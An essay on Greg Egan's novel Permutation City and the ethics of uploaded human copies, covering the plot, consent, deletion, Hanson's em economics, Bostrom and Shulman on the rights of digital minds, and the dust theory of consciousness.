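# Greg Egan's Permutation City and the ethics of uploaded copies

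## The novel and its world of Copies

*Permutation City* is a 1994 science fiction novel by the Australian writer Greg Egan. Many of its characters are Copies, Egan's capitalized "word" for computer simulations of particular people, which a clinic builds from a scan of someone's brain and body. Outside the novel, this is usually called brain emulation or mind uploading. Nobody has ever uploaded a person, but people argue about what we would owe to an uploaded mind: whether the owner of the hardware may switch it off or put it to work, whether it matters how fast or how many times it runs, and whether a programmer who simulates a world of living creatures is responsible for their pain. All of these problems come up in Egan's plot. Some writers in the debate quote him, and others arrived at the same problems independently.

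Egan, born in Perth in 1961, writes hard science fiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* puts him alongside Ted Chiang as perhaps the genre's "most rigorous and challenging author of speculations". The novel grew out of "Dust", a story published in *Asimov's Science Fiction* in 1992, in which a Copy comes to suspect that his mind could assemble itself out of events scattered at random. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, describes how Egan then applied this idea to the story itself by cutting it up and scattering the pieces through the longer book. The chapter headings are anagrams of the title (the prologue's is "Rip, tie, cut toy man"), as is every line of a twenty-line poem at the front. The novel won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award in 1995.

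### Making and running a Copy

Most of the technical detail in Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) comes early, because the hero of the prologue spends it inspecting his own situation. In June 2045, Paul Durham, of Sydney, wakes in what looks like his bedroom. His last memory seems to be of lying on a trolley at a clinic while technicians prepared him for a scan. He mutters a password, and a control window appears in midair, confirming that he is the Copy and that the man who went in for the scan is alive and well outside the simulation.

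The software computes this Copy's body down to subcellular resolution, with the most detail in his neurons. Coffee wakes him up because the model of each neuron includes simplified but working versions of any caffeine receptors the original cell had. The software only approximates almost everything around him. It traces light rays backwards from the individual cells of his simulated retinas to determine what to draw, with fine detail at the centre of his gaze and little at the edges. When he turns his back on a Bosch painting, it shrinks to a single grey rectangle of the right average brightness. Toast tastes right, but the software doesn't simulate its molecules; it uses rough rules to feed plausible nutrient levels into the model of his gut. The cyclists and pedestrians in the street are a recording, so they feel as hard as steel and push him aside if he stands in their way.

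The simulated brain of Durham's Copy runs seventeen times slower than a living one. This slowdown cuts Copies off from the living. Spending five hours with a Copy takes 85 hours of real time, so most relatives send video recordings instead. When the original Durham talks to his Copy, the Copy hears a short squeak and has to wait for a replay four octaves lower.

Even the wealthiest Copies can run no faster than this factor of seventeen, as Farnell notes, and poorer ones run slower. Buyers and sellers trade computing power worldwide on the QIPS Exchange, named for quadrillion instructions per second. Durham's Copy knows that he is running on a cubic metre of optical crystal in a basement vault, but he doesn't know in which city, because the job would have gone to the lowest bidder.

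About 98 per cent of Copies come from people who were very old or terminally ill, most of whom had already spent millions on medicine. The rich ones live on trust funds, which own computers outright and keep them off the market. A poor Copy has to buy computing time at the going price. Its program moves around the world to wherever processors are cheap, and when the money runs out it stays frozen as a snapshot until prices fall. A Copy that runs too slowly cannot find work, so it struggles to earn enough to run faster. Copies can find company in Slow Clubs, where everyone agrees to run at the speed of the slowest person present.

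Legally, a Copy is software, and no country grants it human rights. Technical software standards require every Copy to have a "bale-out" option, a command with which it can end itself, but the rule has nothing to do with the Copy's interests. Yet, as Hlavaty (2019) points out in *Permutation City by Greg Egan*, Copies keep control of the property of the people they came from. They also worry about political changes that would shut them down. The typical Copy is therefore rich but has no rights, and this combination drives much of the plot. Characters disagree about whether Copies are conscious, but the reader is in less doubt because Egan tells whole chapters from a Copy's point of view.

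Real brain emulation is nowhere near this. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found meaningful progress only in small animals such as worms, flies and larval fish. They reported that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre. The largest complete map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* of September 2026, covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Hobbyists soon had "virtual flies" playing video games, but a wiring diagram lacks the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

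### Durham's experiments and Maria's commission

Durham has already made four Copies of himself, and each shut itself down within fifteen minutes of its own time. The fifth tries to do the same, but the release lever comes away in his hand. The parachute pack that serves as the bale-out icon contains a note from his original, who has disabled the option. Unable to shut himself down, he agrees to collaborate.

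The experiments are about time and causality. In the best known, Durham's computer skips the Copy's mental state forward by ten seconds and then computes the states in between in reverse order. The order of computation makes no difference to what the Copy experiences. Durham arrives at the dust theory, the hypothesis that a mind exists wherever its successive states can be found, however scattered in space and time.

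In Hlavaty's summary, the Copy who performed the experiments turns out to be the flesh-and-blood Durham, who was drugged and placed in a staged setting so that he would think he was a Copy. Durham does not accept this as the whole truth. He believes that he has lived through twenty-three alternative existences. In his experiments he seemed to be a Copy, the computer shut him down, and he woke to find some other explanation for what he remembered.

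Five years later he approaches Maria Deluca, an unemployed programmer who is running out of money and cannot stop using the Autoverse. The Autoverse is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a limited number of states. A computer updates the grid step by step by applying the same fixed rule to every cell and its neighbours. (John Conway's Game of Life is a well-known real example.) The Autoverse's rule produces an artificial chemistry that is much cruder than real chemistry but has no exceptions, and everything that happens in the Autoverse results from that rule. In a Copy's world, by contrast, the toast is faked with rules of thumb and the street is a film. Enthusiasts keep colonies of a designed microbe, *Autobacterium lamberti*, and try to get it to evolve, which is extremely hard, but Maria succeeds.

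Durham asks Maria to design the seed of an entire biosphere for the Autoverse, modelled down to the molecules. The job pays well, and she wants money to have her dying mother scanned. But the work looks pointless because, according to Egan's 2007 synopsis of *Permutation City*, all the world's computers together could not run an Autoverse large enough for the seed to grow in.

Maria then learns that the police are investigating Durham for fraud. He has been collecting two million ecus each from wealthy Copies, including Thomas Riemann, who is haunted by a killing he committed when he had a body. Durham warns his clients, plausibly, that projects to steer the weather will compete with Copies for the world's processors, and he offers them a place on a computer that will never slow down and that nobody can switch off. When Maria confronts him, he explains that there is no such computer. He plans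 to run a simulated universe on ordinary hardware for a minute or two and then delete it. If the dust theory is right, the universe will continue without any hardware.

### Elysium and the Lambertians

The simulated universe is called Elysium, and beneath it is a second cellular automaton, the TVC (for Turing, von Neumann and Chiang). The TVC has six dimensions and is full of computers that build more computers at the edges, so its processing power grows without end. According to Shalizi's 1998 review, *Simulated Leibniz*, a physical computer runs the automaton, the automaton contains a computer, and the mind is a program on that inner computer.

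Durham starts the TVC in a "Garden-of-Eden configuration", a state that no earlier state could have produced. He reasons that anyone inside who traces history back to this state will have found the only history there is, which rules out the rival explanations that have troubled him. In 2009, after a mathematician wrote to him, Egan conceded a flaw in this reasoning in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions. By a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill, an automaton with such a starting state must also have two different states that lead to the same next state. An inhabitant looking back from that next state cannot tell which of the two came before it.

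Durham also includes Maria's planet in Elysium so that the inhabitants will one day have something truly alien to meet. Malcolm Carter, an architect of virtual worlds, builds them a city called Permutation City and, without telling Durham, hides two poor Copies named Peer and Kate in its code. Maria agrees to be scanned once Durham promises to wake her Copy only if he has to. The launch goes as planned, and the computers stop. That night Durham kills himself, confident that he is already living in Elysium.

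The second half of the book takes place inside Elysium, so within the story the dust theory has passed its test. Durham wakes Maria's Copy after seven thousand years of Elysian time, and she is furious with him for it. Her microbes have evolved into the Lambertians, insect-like beings who think in swarms. Durham can no longer pause their world or slow it beyond a certain point, and he suspects that the laws of Elysium itself are breaking down. He wants to contact the Lambertians, although the Elysians have forbidden it.

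Durham and Maria enter the Autoverse with two companions and present themselves to the Lambertians as their creators. The Lambertians are unconvinced, because they already have a satisfactory explanation of their world that doesn't require a creator. As that explanation prevails, Elysium's own rules stop making sense and it begins to fall apart. The inhabitants flee into a new universe that Durham starts from a fresh Garden-of-Eden configuration. Riemann stays behind, having found his way to a history in which he saves his victim. Durham, tired after so many lives, would rather not go on, but Maria talks him into coming. In an epilogue, the original, flesh-and-blood Maria mourns Durham on Earth, where she has no sign that any of it happened.

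The ending puzzles many readers, since on the plain dust theory nothing should be able to destroy Elysium. Farnell takes the collapse as a verdict: life that grows from the bottom up defeats minds that merely imitate human ones, and the dream of immortality goes down with them. Egan's own account is more modest. He was dissatisfied with the dust theory in a way that he could never make precise, and he wanted to hint at some deeper principle that the Elysians had missed. (What he regrets most is something else, his uncritical treatment of letting intelligent life evolve in the Autoverse.)

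### Admirers and satires

The novel's most prominent admirer in debates about artificial intelligence is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and wrote with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. He called *Permutation City* "simply the best science-fiction book ever written". *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* reproduces the line from a review. This praise does not establish that the novel influenced his ideas. He credits a later Egan novel, *Diaspora* (1997), with changing his thinking.

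Egan's later novel *Zendegi* (2010) satirises enthusiasts for uploading and superintelligent AI. Nate Caplan, who introduces himself by his IQ of 160 and blogs at a site called Overpowering Falsehood, offers half a million dollars to be the first person uploaded. The Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project plans to build a machine that will design its own successor, and so on until one has the powers of a god. A billionaire leaves the project his fortune in the hope of living forever, but he dies, and the project spends the five billion dollars on salaries and talk. One reviewer found the satire rather feeble, and thought Egan was too nice and not a good enough mimic to do it well.

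"Death and the Gorgon", a story in *Asimov's* for January/February 2024, is harsher. A sheriff in small-town Colorado investigates the destruction of a vault of frozen heads and uncovers a charity called Optimized Giving, which runs a lottery offering the terminally ill free cryonic suspension. She comes to suspect that the winners earn their places by carrying out contract killings. Egan is satirizing the longtermist wing of effective altruism, whose members give great weight to the far future when deciding how to do good. *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, an essay by a self-confessed member of the subculture, grants that the resemblance is real and that the movement has earned some mockery. But it objects that Egan dismisses arguments about simulations and powerful AI without answering them, which it finds strange from a novelist whose software minds take on engineering projects of astronomical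 size.

The essay also describes a Twitter exchange in which someone remarked that it was funny that people on LessWrong, this circle's main web forum, like Egan's books. Egan replied that some of them still like the "early, funny ones" from before "the cult" existed. *Permutation City* is one of those early books, and the essay's author admits to treasuring it.

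## Consent, labour and self-alteration among Copies

### Agreeing to be copied

Durham can defend disabling his fifth Copy's bale-out option on the grounds that the Copy remembers planning the experiments and went willingly to the scan. A promise made one day still binds a person the next, and the Copy's memories connect him to Durham's promise about as well as that person's memories connect him to his own.

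Durham's consent is questionable because he gives nothing up. A patient's consent to surgery carries weight partly because the patient will feel the pain, but when Durham agrees, somebody else wakes up inside the computer. He also has very good evidence that the Copy will refuse. The four earlier Copies, which had his memories and temperament, all quit, and he responded by removing the option to quit. Hlavaty notes that this was illegal and that most newly made Copies choose to be turned off. In Egan's world, a person's wish to be scanned is therefore a poor guide to what the Copy will want.

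The revelation that Durham is the original man, not a Copy, makes the case odder. According to SuperSummary, his partner Elizabeth arranged the deception, with his memories from after the scan suppressed, so that he could experience what his Copies had endured. If he agreed to this beforehand, only one person was ever involved, and the question of whether a Copy inherits its original's promises does not arise. But he still woke up wanting to leave and could not, because of a decision he no longer remembered. Medical researchers let volunteers withdraw at any time, even if they sincerely agreed to take part, and that rule seems right for Durham, as it would for a Copy.

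Maria's case is closer to a contract. Durham had promised to wake her Copy only if he had to, and she didn't believe that Elysium would last, so she agreed to something she never expected to happen. The living Maria kept her fee and her life in Sydney, while her Copy woke with no way home. Durham arguably kept his word, but the terms were fair only to the living Maria. Maria's dying mother, Francesca, refuses the scan that Maria hoped to pay for, and her refusal is effective because it comes before a Copy is made.

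Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, describes a similar bargain in commercial terms. An uploaded contract lawyer considers an offer to copy her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start from scratch, perhaps owing money for its own brain and body. Hanson thinks she might reasonably agree if she decides that the copy would consider its life worth living. This is a better test than Durham's because it depends on how the copy would see its own life, but it is still applied by the lawyer, who keeps what the copy loses.

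Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman apply the test after creation. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative principles, they propose that creators should design and treat AIs so that the AIs are likely to approve of having been created. Durham's fifth Copy immediately disapproves. Maria's Copy also disapproves on waking, though by the end of the novel she values her life enough to talk Durham out of ending his.

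### Deleting a copy

Whether deleting a copy is killing seems to depend on how much would be lost. Hanson imagines an upload who spins off a copy for a risky venture, knowing that the copy will probably run out of money and face eviction from its hardware. Some people would regard the eviction as death. Others would think it no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, since they would lose only their experiences after the copying. The second view is at least tempting for Durham's first four Copies, who each lasted a quarter of an hour and left a living Durham behind. It has no appeal for Maria's Copy after she has lived in Elysium for a while, because nobody else remembers that life.

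Hanson expects evolution to favour uploads who take the relaxed view of deletion, because they will accept more profitable gambles. His prediction gives us no reason to think this view is correct, because a population descended entirely from people who did not mind being deleted would say that deletion is fine whether or not it is.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, worry about the same pressure. If an owner can delete a mind and immediately load a newer edition on the same hardware, doing so will often be profitable. This could produce huge numbers of psychologically mature minds that are able to live for a very long time but die almost immediately after they are created. If dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived long, these minds have an especially strong claim to more time. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy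 is a new person or another instance of the old one.

Freezing is different. A poor Copy frozen for lack of money has lost nothing permanently, provided that somebody eventually restarts it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AIs so that society can compensate them later for restrictions it imposed for safety's sake. Storing a mind should cost far less than running it, so an owner who erases one has little excuse for not archiving it instead. (Durham would say that no deletion kills anybody, but that depends on the dust theory.)

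### Hanson's wage argument

Hanson published his essay in the magazine *Extropy* the same year as Egan's novel, and later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). Nothing in the essay suggests that he had Egan in mind. He points readers to Charles Platt's *The Silicon Man* for fiction about uploading.

He assumes that engineers learn to copy brains before they learn to write human-level AI, so human skill is still valuable when it becomes possible to duplicate it. A copy of a trained lawyer needs no further upbringing or education. As long as contract lawyers earn more than a copy costs, someone will lend the money to make another, and each new copy lowers the wage a little. Even if most uploads refuse to take part, a few willing ones can fill the whole profession, and the wage falls to the lowest that any of them will accept.

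The ingredients of his argument add up to a simple formula:

wage = running cost + (training cost ÷ number of copies) + margin

The running cost is the yearly cost of hardware and power. The margin is whatever the least demanding upload insists on beyond that. Suppose it costs $5,000 a year to run a lawyer, her training costs $500,000 spread over a ten-year career, and she wants $1,000 a year for herself. If she is the only copy, she has to earn 5,000 + 50,000 + 1,000 = $56,000 a year. If a thousand copies split the training cost, each one's share is only $50 a year, and the wage can fall to $6,050. A human lawyer who needs $20,000 a year for food and rent cannot compete, even if she is just as good.

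What happens to the margin depends on what uploads want, which Hanson expects to change quickly. He predicts that lenders will look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since they are the most likely to repay. The uploads who multiply will be those who value life even when it is hard. He doesn't expect them to become as poor as possible, because some comforts improve their work enough to cover their cost, but he expects other luxuries to disappear.

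Copies could also be stolen. Hanson warns that an upload who loses a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies "tortured into working ..." in hidden places. To guard against this, he suggests, uploads might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct, and might be wary of travelling as data. Bostrom and Shulman note that software piracy could legally amount to kidnapping.

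Little of this happens in *Permutation City* because computing is too expensive. At a slowdown of seventeen, a Copy who worked around the clock would get through less than an hour and a half of work a day. Hanson imagines uploads who think about 260 times faster than we do, in bodies seven millimetres tall, and each could do more than four thousand times as much work in a day as one of Egan's Copies. Nobody would borrow money to mass-produce Egan's Copies, and the typical one is too rich to need a job. But if processors became cheap enough for Hanson's labour market to develop, the Copies' lack of legal rights would be alarming.

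The obvious objection is that Hanson describes exploitation on an enormous scale, since most of the population would work for little more than their upkeep and many would be born in debt. Hanson replies that the copies show by their choices that they prefer many poorer selves to one richer self, much as parents accept the expense of children. He is surely right that a poor and busy life can be worth living, since most people in history were poor and many were glad to be alive.

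But his reply relies too heavily on choice. Lenders in his world seek out the people most willing to accept bad terms and then copy them by the million, so near-universal consent would mainly reflect how well the lenders had chosen. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put an AI capable of informed consent to work without it, but also that consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant individual can copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* has a smaller version of the problem. Its "digients" are software creatures raised rather like children, and one question in the story, which T. S. Miller describes in a Strange Horizons review, is whether they may choose to join a venture that would sell copies of them for sex.

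Hanson's account of who gets the money is also awkward. If the law allows it, people who own shares in the firms lending to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer. He would tax uploads and copies to help those who lose out, but he admits in a footnote that, counting per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He warns against treating uploads as property or slaves, though his argument is mostly that segregated groups tend to rebel.

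The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), makes a different criticism of *The Age of Em*. He thinks Hanson claims to set aside the question of whether ems are conscious while tacitly assuming that they are as human as we are. He says a true agnostic would have given biological people about half the book, but they get about 2 per cent. The exploitation objection needs the same assumption, since you cannot exploit a program that feels and wants nothing.

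### Rights when minds can multiply

Giving Copies the same rights as everyone else would be difficult if, as Shulman and Bostrom argue, some of our ordinary rights only work because people reproduce slowly. Under a universal basic income, for example, a fast-copying population soon exhausts the budget if each new copy is entitled to a full payment. If the government instead divides a fixed sum equally, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive. Allocating the money by how much each recipient benefits also leaves humans worse off, because the same amount might support a human for a day or a digital mind for a year.

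Copying also undermines one person, one vote, because whoever can afford the most copies of themselves wins the election. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them. To consider limits on reproduction, they imagine a machine that lets humans turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes. We would surely regulate its use, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover each child's needs, or by issuing permits under a quota. If we would accept such a rule for ourselves, they reason, we may apply it to digital minds without discriminating against them.

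This is a sensible test, and it constrains humans too. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They allow that very alien minds may be owed different treatment, but say explicitly that this exception does not apply to emulations. On their view, Egan's Copies are victims of prejudice. It would be fair to limit how many voters Thomas Riemann may create, but not to let somebody switch him off for being software.

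The more unsettling part of their argument concerns resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A simple utilitarian would give digital minds everything and let humanity die out. They propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. The utilitarian would lose almost nothing. They think humans could find this over 90 per cent as good as having everything, because total resources would be so vast.

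*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a commentary on the EA Forum, argues that the paper conflates two ideas. The paper defines a "super-beneficiary" as an individual who is exceptionally good at turning resources into well-being, but then counts rapid copying as a way of producing one. A million Copies of Maria would have a million claims, but no single claim would be stronger than hers. This objection seems correct for emulations, and it makes the number of copies the main thing to regulate. In Egan's world, Copies are not numerous because they are so expensive to run.

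In the later *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman make a controversial exception to equal treatment: copies made by illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with other origins, to remove the incentive for making them. This punishes the copies for something their creator did, which is hard to reconcile with the other propositions, but without some such rule the creator gains the copies' votes. Bostrom and Shulman also want society to be able to inspect private computers for abused or imprisoned minds. The inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime and then erases its memory of everything else.

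*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if someone were updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic categories won't survive an intelligence explosion. That criticism may be right about AIs in general, but it is weaker for Copies, because they are modelled on actual people. Even Copies, however, can stop resembling those people if they start editing themselves.

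### Peer's table legs

Peer, one of the two stowaways in Elysium's code, has a program called an exoself that sits outside his simulated mind and changes what he cares about at random intervals. When we meet him in his workshop, he has made 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Before that he did original work in group theory, and before that he wrote over three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets. He once spent sixty-seven years studying the brain. He found each of these pursuits completely absorbing at the time.

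Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the passage at the start of his 2008 essay *Complex Novelty* and calls it "utterly horrifying", though he admires the novel. He describes his whole "Fun Theory" series, about what would make a very long life worth living, as a possible reply to Egan. He objects that Peer learns nothing from the latest table leg that he didn't learn from the earlier ones. He argues that a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time", and that if Peer is going to rewire himself to enjoy making table legs, he might as well rewire himself to enjoy tic-tac-toe.

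Yudkowsky then asks whether an immortal would run out of better things to do. Learning uses up fun, since nobody can discover the tricks of a Rubik's Cube twice, and a cleverer mind uses it up faster. But a cleverer mind can also tackle problems that used to be impossible, just as humans can enjoy the Cube and chimpanzees can't. He argues that the supply of worthwhile problems grows with the mind, and that even slow growth would provide more than anyone could get through. He admits that this is suggestive rather than conclusive.

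The essay misreads Egan in one place, as a commenter under it noticed. Peer makes table legs because his exoself chose that vocation at random, not because he has run out of interesting problems, and his next vocation is already overdue. Another commenter mentions a mathematics professor who has made a great many archery bows and apparently still enjoys it.

The remaining disagreement is about value. One reader replies that if Peer has wired himself to get complete satisfaction from table legs, then he has it, and no alternative is more meaningful. He hurts nobody. Philosophers have argued over a very similar case, in which a man's great wish is to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom mention that some philosophers deny that satisfying such an unreasonable wish adds to a person's well-being. Yudkowsky's objection depends on a similar denial, which is difficult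 to justify to someone who is happy with what he is doing.

A commenter in the same thread makes a better argument against Peer, which is that "I won't mind once I've changed" would also justify shooting yourself. The self who decides and the self who lives with the decision are in some ways like two people, so you owe your future self roughly what you owe a stranger. This puts Peer in Durham's position. The carpenter he becomes never chose to make table legs and can't object, because the exoself has removed the part of him that would.

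Peer's case is milder than Durham's or that of Hanson's lawyers, because he isn't suffering and nobody profits from his contentment. The random schedule also protects him from the kind of self-modification that Bostrom and Shulman fear most, a change that destroys the wish to undo it. They suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind watch the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. Peer could have kept such a snapshot, and if it saw the warehouse and approved, it would be hard to say who had been wronged.

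### Partial copies in *Zendegi*

Peer is a complete person who edits himself, but the copies in Egan's *Zendegi* (2010) are incomplete from the start. Nasim, who has worked on mapping the human brain, uses a technique called side-loading to build "Proxies", characters for a virtual-reality platform, from brain scans. Her great success is a Proxy of the captain of Iran's football team. The Proxy has his motor skills but not his personality, which the technology couldn't copy and the legal agreements ruled out. His consent is easy to understand because he has licensed a skill.

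Martin, a journalist living in Iran, fears that he will die before his son grows up, so he asks Nasim to make a Proxy of him that can help raise the boy according to Martin's values. Nate Caplan, who is paying for the work, asks Nasim whether she is prepared to put a "botched creation out of its misery" if it fails. In some of the test runs, the Proxy behaves in disturbing ways. Miller observes in Strange Horizons that it isn't fully human and, worse, isn't fully not human either.

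Martin's case raises a harder problem of consent than Maria's. Her Copy can at least understand the agreement and be angry about it. Martin is agreeing on behalf of a Proxy that may inherit his love for his son without the judgement to decide whether it wants the job. If Nasim ends the Proxy, she can't settle whether she has killed someone by asking what Martin would have wanted, because the Proxy is not Martin. It may also be unable to tell her what it wants.

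The novel closes with the line "If you want to make it human, make it whole." The blog review *Egan* (2022) reads this as a technical point, that copying part of a brain's function isn't enough, and doubts that Egan was repudiating his earlier books. The line also works as moral advice, because a maker who leaves out the parts of a person that could refuse has not obtained anyone's consent.

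## Dust theory and whether it matters which minds are run

If Durham wronged his fifth Copy, he did it by running him. Hanson's lenders and Nasim, with her Proxies, likewise start programs that may leave somebody worse off. The dust theory threatens this reasoning because it implies that the Copy's experiences would have occurred whether or not anyone ran him.

### From scrambled time to dust

Durham's Copy counts aloud in his simulated room while the original Durham interferes with the computation. Suppose the counting takes five states, A to E. If the computer pauses for an hour between B and C, the Copy can't notice, because neither state contains any trace of the hour. If the computer produces the states in the order D, B, C, E, A, the counting still feels normal to him, because C includes a memory of B and no memory of D. Durham then spreads the work across separate machines, and the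 Copy counts as before.

The Copy concludes that only the content of his states joins them into a life, regardless of when or where each one occurs or what causes it. If so, a computer is just a reliable way to produce them. If the states occurred by accident, one in a cloud of interstellar dust and the next in another galaxy a million years earlier, they would fit together equally well, and he would go on counting.

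That last step goes well beyond the experiments. In every trial, a computer calculated all of the states, and none arose by chance.

Egan admits that the trials have weaknesses. He says it would almost certainly be impossible to compute the Copy's state ten seconds ahead without first computing thousands of states in between. (The Hashlife algorithm can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in the Game of Life, but he doubts that anything similar would work for a human body.) He suggests that Durham could have got around this by computing the intermediate states with the data so scrambled that no outsider would recognise a person in it. But that computation would still run forwards, so if the scrambling makes no difference to the Copy, as Durham believes, the Copy would already have lived through the ten seconds in the right order before the backward run began.

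Egan also agrees that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's final state follows from his initial state however the computer gets there, so he was bound to report that he felt normal. The Copy realises this. Egan's defence is that a man so obsessed might well try the experiments anyway, in case something surprised him.

### The rock that counts to three

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave another form of the underlying argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. John Searle made a similar point by saying that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor under some description of its molecules.

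Take a counter that goes from 0 to 3, and a rock. Record the exact physical condition of the rock at four moments. Its atoms never stop jostling, so the four conditions will all be different. Now write a table:

| Moment | Condition of the rock | State of the counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | 0 |
| 2 | R2 | 1 |
| 3 | R3 | 2 |
| 4 | R4 | 3 |

According to the table, the rock has counted to three. With a long enough table, the same rock also goes through the states of Durham's Copy as he looks for the bale-out lever.

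Putnam took this as a refutation of the idea that minds are computations. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) revives it to make the same case, arguing that a theory of consciousness that can't distinguish conscious systems from rocks hasn't explained consciousness. Someone already sure that minds are computations could conclude instead that rocks are full of minds. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) briefly mentions a middle course, which is to restrict which mappings count.

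According to David Chalmers, a system implements a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly given other inputs. If a real counter had a reset button and somebody had pressed it at moment 3, the counter would have gone back to 0. We have no reason to think that poking the rock at moment 3 would have put it back into condition R1. So the rock doesn't implement the counter, even though somebody has numbered its four conditions.

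This reply also counts against Durham's trials. In a normal run, altering the Copy's state at five seconds would change his state at six seconds. In the backward run, the computer produces the six-second state first, so the same alteration would not affect it. By Chalmers's standard, the backward run is more like a film of the Copy than like the Copy himself.

But it isn't obvious that a film of a computation lacks consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the philosopher Colin Klein's reply that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, adds that playing back a recording of a computer's internal states is physically indistinguishable from the original run. Two counters, one with a broken reset button, go through exactly the same states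 if nobody presses either button. If the counters were people, it would be very strange for a broken button that nobody pressed to make one of them unconscious.

This is probably the best argument for Durham's view, but it supports less than he needs. It may show that a recording of a Copy is conscious, but not that a rock is. A recording contains the Copy's states, whereas in the rock example everything about the Copy is in the table. *The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) makes the related point that the single character "0" specifies every possible universe if you choose the right decoding language, but somebody has to specify that language.

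Some readers have told Egan that a sequence of states can be conscious only if earlier states really cause later ones. He answers that, on the dust theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states. Many philosophers since Hume have held a similar view. But a correlation needs repetition. In a real counter, 1 leads to 2 every time, whereas each row of the table applies only once, and its author could have matched R3 with any number. So someone who thinks that causes are only regularities can still deny that the rock has the right regularities.

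A defender of dust theory can reply that, in a large enough universe, the right regularities will also occur somewhere by accident. That may be true, but then it matters how often they occur compared with everything else that would occur by accident.

### Too much order

Egan says he takes the dust theory "not very seriously", although he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. He objects that the world is far too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, arrangements that surrounded them with chaos would vastly outnumber those with uniform physical laws.

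Suppose that thirty yes-or-no facts about your surroundings make no difference to your survival. These facts have 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, possible combinations. If the laws of physics permit just one of them, there are about a billion disorderly arrangements for each orderly one, and under the pure dust theory all of them are equally real. On that theory, you should be astonished to find all thirty facts in order, and the actual world contains far more than thirty such facts.

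Minds need far less order than our world has, so the claim that they can only exist in orderly worlds doesn't explain the order we see. Durham's Copy gets by in a room where the toast has no molecules and the painting turns grey when he looks away. In our world, toast is made of molecules, and distant galaxies follow the same physics as objects on Earth.

The usual repair is to give each arrangement a weight, or measure, that is larger for simpler ones. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), the physicist Max Tegmark suggests a weight of 2^−n for a structure that takes *n* bits to describe. Suppose a five-bit program generates the orderly arrangement of our thirty facts. Each disorderly arrangement takes 31 bits, thirty to spell it out and one to mark it as a list rather than a rule. The orderly arrangement then has a weight of 1/32, and the billion disorderly ones have a combined weight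 of about 1/2. The odds against order are now about 16 to 1, instead of a billion to 1.

The improvement is even greater if you have already checked twenty of the facts and they all follow the rule. If all arrangements count equally, the odds are still 1,023 to 1 against the other ten doing the same. With the weights, the odds are about 65,000 to 1 in favour. Unlike the pure theory, weighting by simplicity therefore gives an observer good reason to expect the next ten seconds to resemble the last ten.

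Tegmark's main worry about this repair is that the weights depend on how you encode structures as strings of bits, and no choice of encoding is obviously right. Nothing about the dust favours simple arrangements either, so anyone who adds a measure is adding a law of nature and giving up the idea that the dust is enough by itself.

A measure would also have helped Durham, who hoped that Elysium's Garden-of-Eden start would leave him with only one possible past. A toy world with four states shows why it doesn't. If no state leads to the first, all four must lead to the other three, so at least two of them lead to the same state, which therefore has two possible pasts. (Moore and Myhill's theorem covers the much harder case of an infinite grid.) With a measure, Durham could have argued that the simple history was likelier, but that would not have given him the proof of his sanity that he wanted.

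### Moravec, Tegmark and Mueller

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) reached almost the same theory without mentioning Egan, who recommends the essay and calls its ideas "essentially identical" to his own. Moravec begins with the fact that programmers can re-encode a simulation's data however they like, so long as they change the viewing program to match. In the extreme case, the viewing program is a giant lookup table, and a ticking clock is enough to run the world. But a reader could go through the table at any pace, so even the clock is unnecessary. He concludes that possible worlds exist in their own right, as Plato thought numbers did, and that simulations only let us look at them. He also has a version of the simplicity repair, arguing that we are more likely to stumble across the number 5 than 53783425456, because fewer digits have to fall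 into place, and that for the same reason we should expect to find ourselves in one of the simplest worlds that could contain us.

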